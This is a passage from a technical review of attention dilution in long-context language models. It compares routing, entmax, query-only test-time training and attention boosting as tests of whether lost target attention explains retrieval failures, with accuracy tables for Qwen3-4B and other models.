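Training with the multiplier also doesn't necessarily expose a model to the sharpness it will use on longer inputs. BlockSearch was always trained with 256 documents, so log N should have been nearly constant. At 10,000 documents, log N is 1.66 times as large, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6. That is a much bigger change than the one that harmed Llama. BlockSearch may tolerate it because it performs only one task, in which selecting a document sharply is nearly always useful.

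### Removing the competitors

Routing needs no retraining. At layer 16, it takes each head's highest score for any token in a document and adds these up to score the document. The model keeps the 256 highest-scoring documents, and later layers attend only to those. Gollapudi and colleagues included routing mainly to test their diagnosis.

With 10,000 MS MARCO documents, the shortlist contained the target for 96% of queries. The unmodified model could therefore still distinguish the target from most of the collection at layer 16, even though it almost never gave the right code. Removing the 9,744 documents outside the shortlist from the later layers raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 18.8%, and the target was among its top five answers for 47.5% of queries. The model's weights did not change, and neither did the target's keys and values up to layer 16.

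This is what dilution predicts, but two other explanations fit as well. Routing removes the wrong documents' content as well as their share of attention, and such content made up most of BlockSearch's output at 10,000 documents. The shortlist is also exactly as long as the collections in training, so the later layers may do better because they were trained at that length. To check the first explanation, researchers could keep all the documents in the denominator but set the values of those outside the shortlist to zero. Trying shortlists of other lengths would help to check the second.

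### Giving weak tokens no weight at all

Entmax, the sparse alternative to softmax introduced earlier, uses the formula

weight = max(0, (α − 1) × score − threshold)^(1/(α − 1))

where α is greater than 1 and the threshold makes the weights sum to one. It follows that any token more than 1/(α − 1) below the top score gets nothing. With α at 2, the cutoff is at most 1 nat.

Under entmax, a target that scores 10 among distractors that score 0 keeps all the attention, whether there are 1,000 distractors or a million. Vasylenko and colleagues prove more generally that adding a token with a low enough score leaves every existing weight unchanged, so weak tokens cannot cause strict dilution under entmax.

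Entmax gives the target less weight than softmax does when a rival token scores higher. If the target scores 10 and the rival 10.35, softmax gives the target a weight of 0.41 and entmax with α = 2 gives it 0.33. If the rival leads by more than 1, this entmax gives the target zero weight, and the attention head passes on none of the target's content.

A fixed cutoff can also discard too much. If scores vary randomly, the distance between the highest and lowest grows with the number of tokens, so fewer tokens stay near the top. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn a multiplier, δ + β(log n)^γ, that depends on the context length n. γ can be negative, which makes the head sharpen less as the context grows. In a language model with 120 million parameters, different heads learned very different patterns, and a multiplier proportional to log n, as in Scalable-Softmax, fitted many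 of them poorly. If larger models behave the same way, a single temperature for all heads will be wrong for some.

Their best-known result comes from a recall task in which the model has to return the values paired with several keys. After training on sequences of only 64 tokens, the adaptive version of entmax reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens, better than softmax, Scalable-Softmax or adaptive temperature. The model used a positional encoding that also helped the other methods. The result shows that a small model can learn to retrieve at a thousand times its training length when weak tokens get zero attention weight. It doesn't explain why existing softmax models fail, since it comes from a new model trained for a synthetic task.

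### Training the queries on the input

Bansal and colleagues instead changed the queries. In their method, query-only test-time training, the model reads the context once and stores its keys and values. It then trains for a few steps on predicting the next token in short passages drawn at random from the context. These steps adjust only the matrices that produce the queries. The model then answers the question.

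Their argument for why this works starts from a loss equal to −log(target weight). A training step on that loss moves the query by

step size / √d × (target's key − average key, weighted by attention)

which brings it closer to the target's key and further from everything else the head attends to. For a small enough step, the target's weight always rises unless the two keys in the formula are already equal. Unlike sharpening, this can move the target past a distractor that outscored it.

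But the proof concerns a different loss from the one the method minimizes. The method has no way to identify the target tokens, and training a model to predict random passages doesn't directly reward attention to the target. The training could still help. To predict the next balance in a bank log, for example, a model has to look up the previous one, and training on such predictions may sharpen its queries for the log in general.

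The table compares Qwen3-4B with and without these updates on the bank logs and code bugs. The figures without updates are the ones given earlier for the model with RoPE, which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Task and context length (tokens) | Accuracy without updates | With updates | Target attention without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank logs, 512 | 36.0% | 28.0% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
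| Bank logs, 2,536 | 6.0% | 14.4% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Bank logs, 5,120 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Bank logs, 9,560 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Code bugs, 512 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Code bugs, 2,050 | 21.6% | 41.6% | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Code bugs, 7,450 | 17.2% | 28.0% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Code bugs, 10,000 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The updates raised both target attention and accuracy in every context longer than 512 tokens. Within each task, all eight settings rank in the same order by target attention as by accuracy. On the code bugs, the model with updates at 10,000 tokens had about the same accuracy as the model without them at 2,050 tokens (20.2% and 21.6%) and about the same target attention (0.35 and 0.38).

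Accuracy on the code bugs mostly recovered at moderate length, reaching 41.6% with 2,050 tokens, compared with 50.0% for the short context without updates.

On the bank logs, by contrast, the updates brought target attention at 2,536 tokens back to 0.41, but accuracy reached only 14.4%. The short log had similar attention, 0.46, and 36.0% accuracy. Comparing the updated model with itself gives the same result. Its target attention was 0.42 at 512 tokens and 0.41 at 2,536, but its accuracy fell from 28.0% to 14.4%. Lower target attention, at least when averaged over all heads, can't explain that drop.

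The extra arithmetic in a longer log probably explains part of it, because the model can't tell that the other lines are correct just by attending to the faulty one. Training coverage may also matter, since the default 32 passages of 128 tokens cover nearly all of a 512-token log but only about a third of a 9,560-token one.

### Did the updates only move attention?

The two conditions in the table differ in more than the updates. The model without updates generated thousands of reasoning tokens, while the updated model used its compute for training. Those reasoning tokens also compete for attention, which could make attention to the target look lower without updates. This effect can't be large in short contexts, since attention to the target was slightly higher without updates at 512 tokens.

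The updates could also help in ways unrelated to finding the target. Training on a document teaches the model about its vocabulary, format and subject, even if only the query parameters change. If the whole benefit came from finding a target, summaries should improve little, because the relevant information is spread over the entire text. Bansal and colleagues do report smaller gains on most summarisation tasks. But the gains were substantial on GovReport, which asks for summaries of government reports. Qwen3-4B scored 24.9 with ordinary answering and 33.5 with updates, while Qwen3-8B rose from 22.0 to 29.8.

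A useful control would apply the same number of updates using passages from another document of the same kind. If accuracy improved as much, the model would have learned the format. Leaving the target out of the training passages would show whether the model had to train on it.

### Moving attention to other words

Dangal and Shakya (2026) report in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that redirecting attention made little difference. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four small models. They had proposed that these tokens pass context along a text, so attending to them more should help the models use earlier words.

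Attention to the boosted words rose by 16% to 24%. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on such a word went from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Accuracy did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, although that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at some short distances and got worse at longer ones, with almost no net effect.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than causing it. The experiment is a weak test of dilution. It boosted words that contain no answer, so any attention they gained had to come from other tokens, possibly including the target. The texts had at most 512 tokens, and the researchers checked the rise in attention only for words five tokens back.

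Their second argument conflicts with their own data. In a separate test, models had to prefer the name from one stated fact over three similar names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Dangal and Shakya say this order is the opposite of what we would expect if losing attention with distance caused the failures. But average attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the models that kept more attention did better. The three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether lost attention caused the failures.

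### Which intervention tests dilution best?

A clean test would raise attention on the target in an already trained model, confirm that it rose, and change nothing else. None of these experiments does all three. The table ranks the main ones by how close they come.

| Intervention | Changes to the trained model | Did researchers measure target attention afterwards? | Main alternative explanation |
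|---|---|---|---|
| Routing in BlockSearch | None | No | It also removes wrong content |
| Query-only training | Query matrices | Yes | The model learns about the document |
| Scalable-Softmax in BlockSearch | Separate training run | Yes | Training changed other abilities |
| Temperature of 0.9 in Llama | None | No | It disturbs heads that don't retrieve |
| Boosting function words | None | No, only attention to the boosted words | The boosted words don't contain the answer |

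Routing is the best test of dilution because it removes competitors without altering the trained weights or identifying the target. Query-only training is nearly as good, and it keeps every competitor in the context. Kukreja and colleagues blocked intrusion heads, which, like routing, has the weakness of removing content as well as competition. Entmax and fine-tuning with adaptive temperature would rank below Scalable-Softmax because they mainly show what a model can do after learning with a different attention function.

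The three highest-ranked interventions all improved accuracy in long contexts, by a lot in BlockSearch and by less on the bank logs. The two interventions that showed no benefit were also the least able to reveal one. A better temperature experiment would sharpen only the retrieval heads of an unmodified model, using neutral text in which those heads already rank the target first. Researchers could then choose the temperature that returns attention on the target to its short-context level and count the remaining errors.
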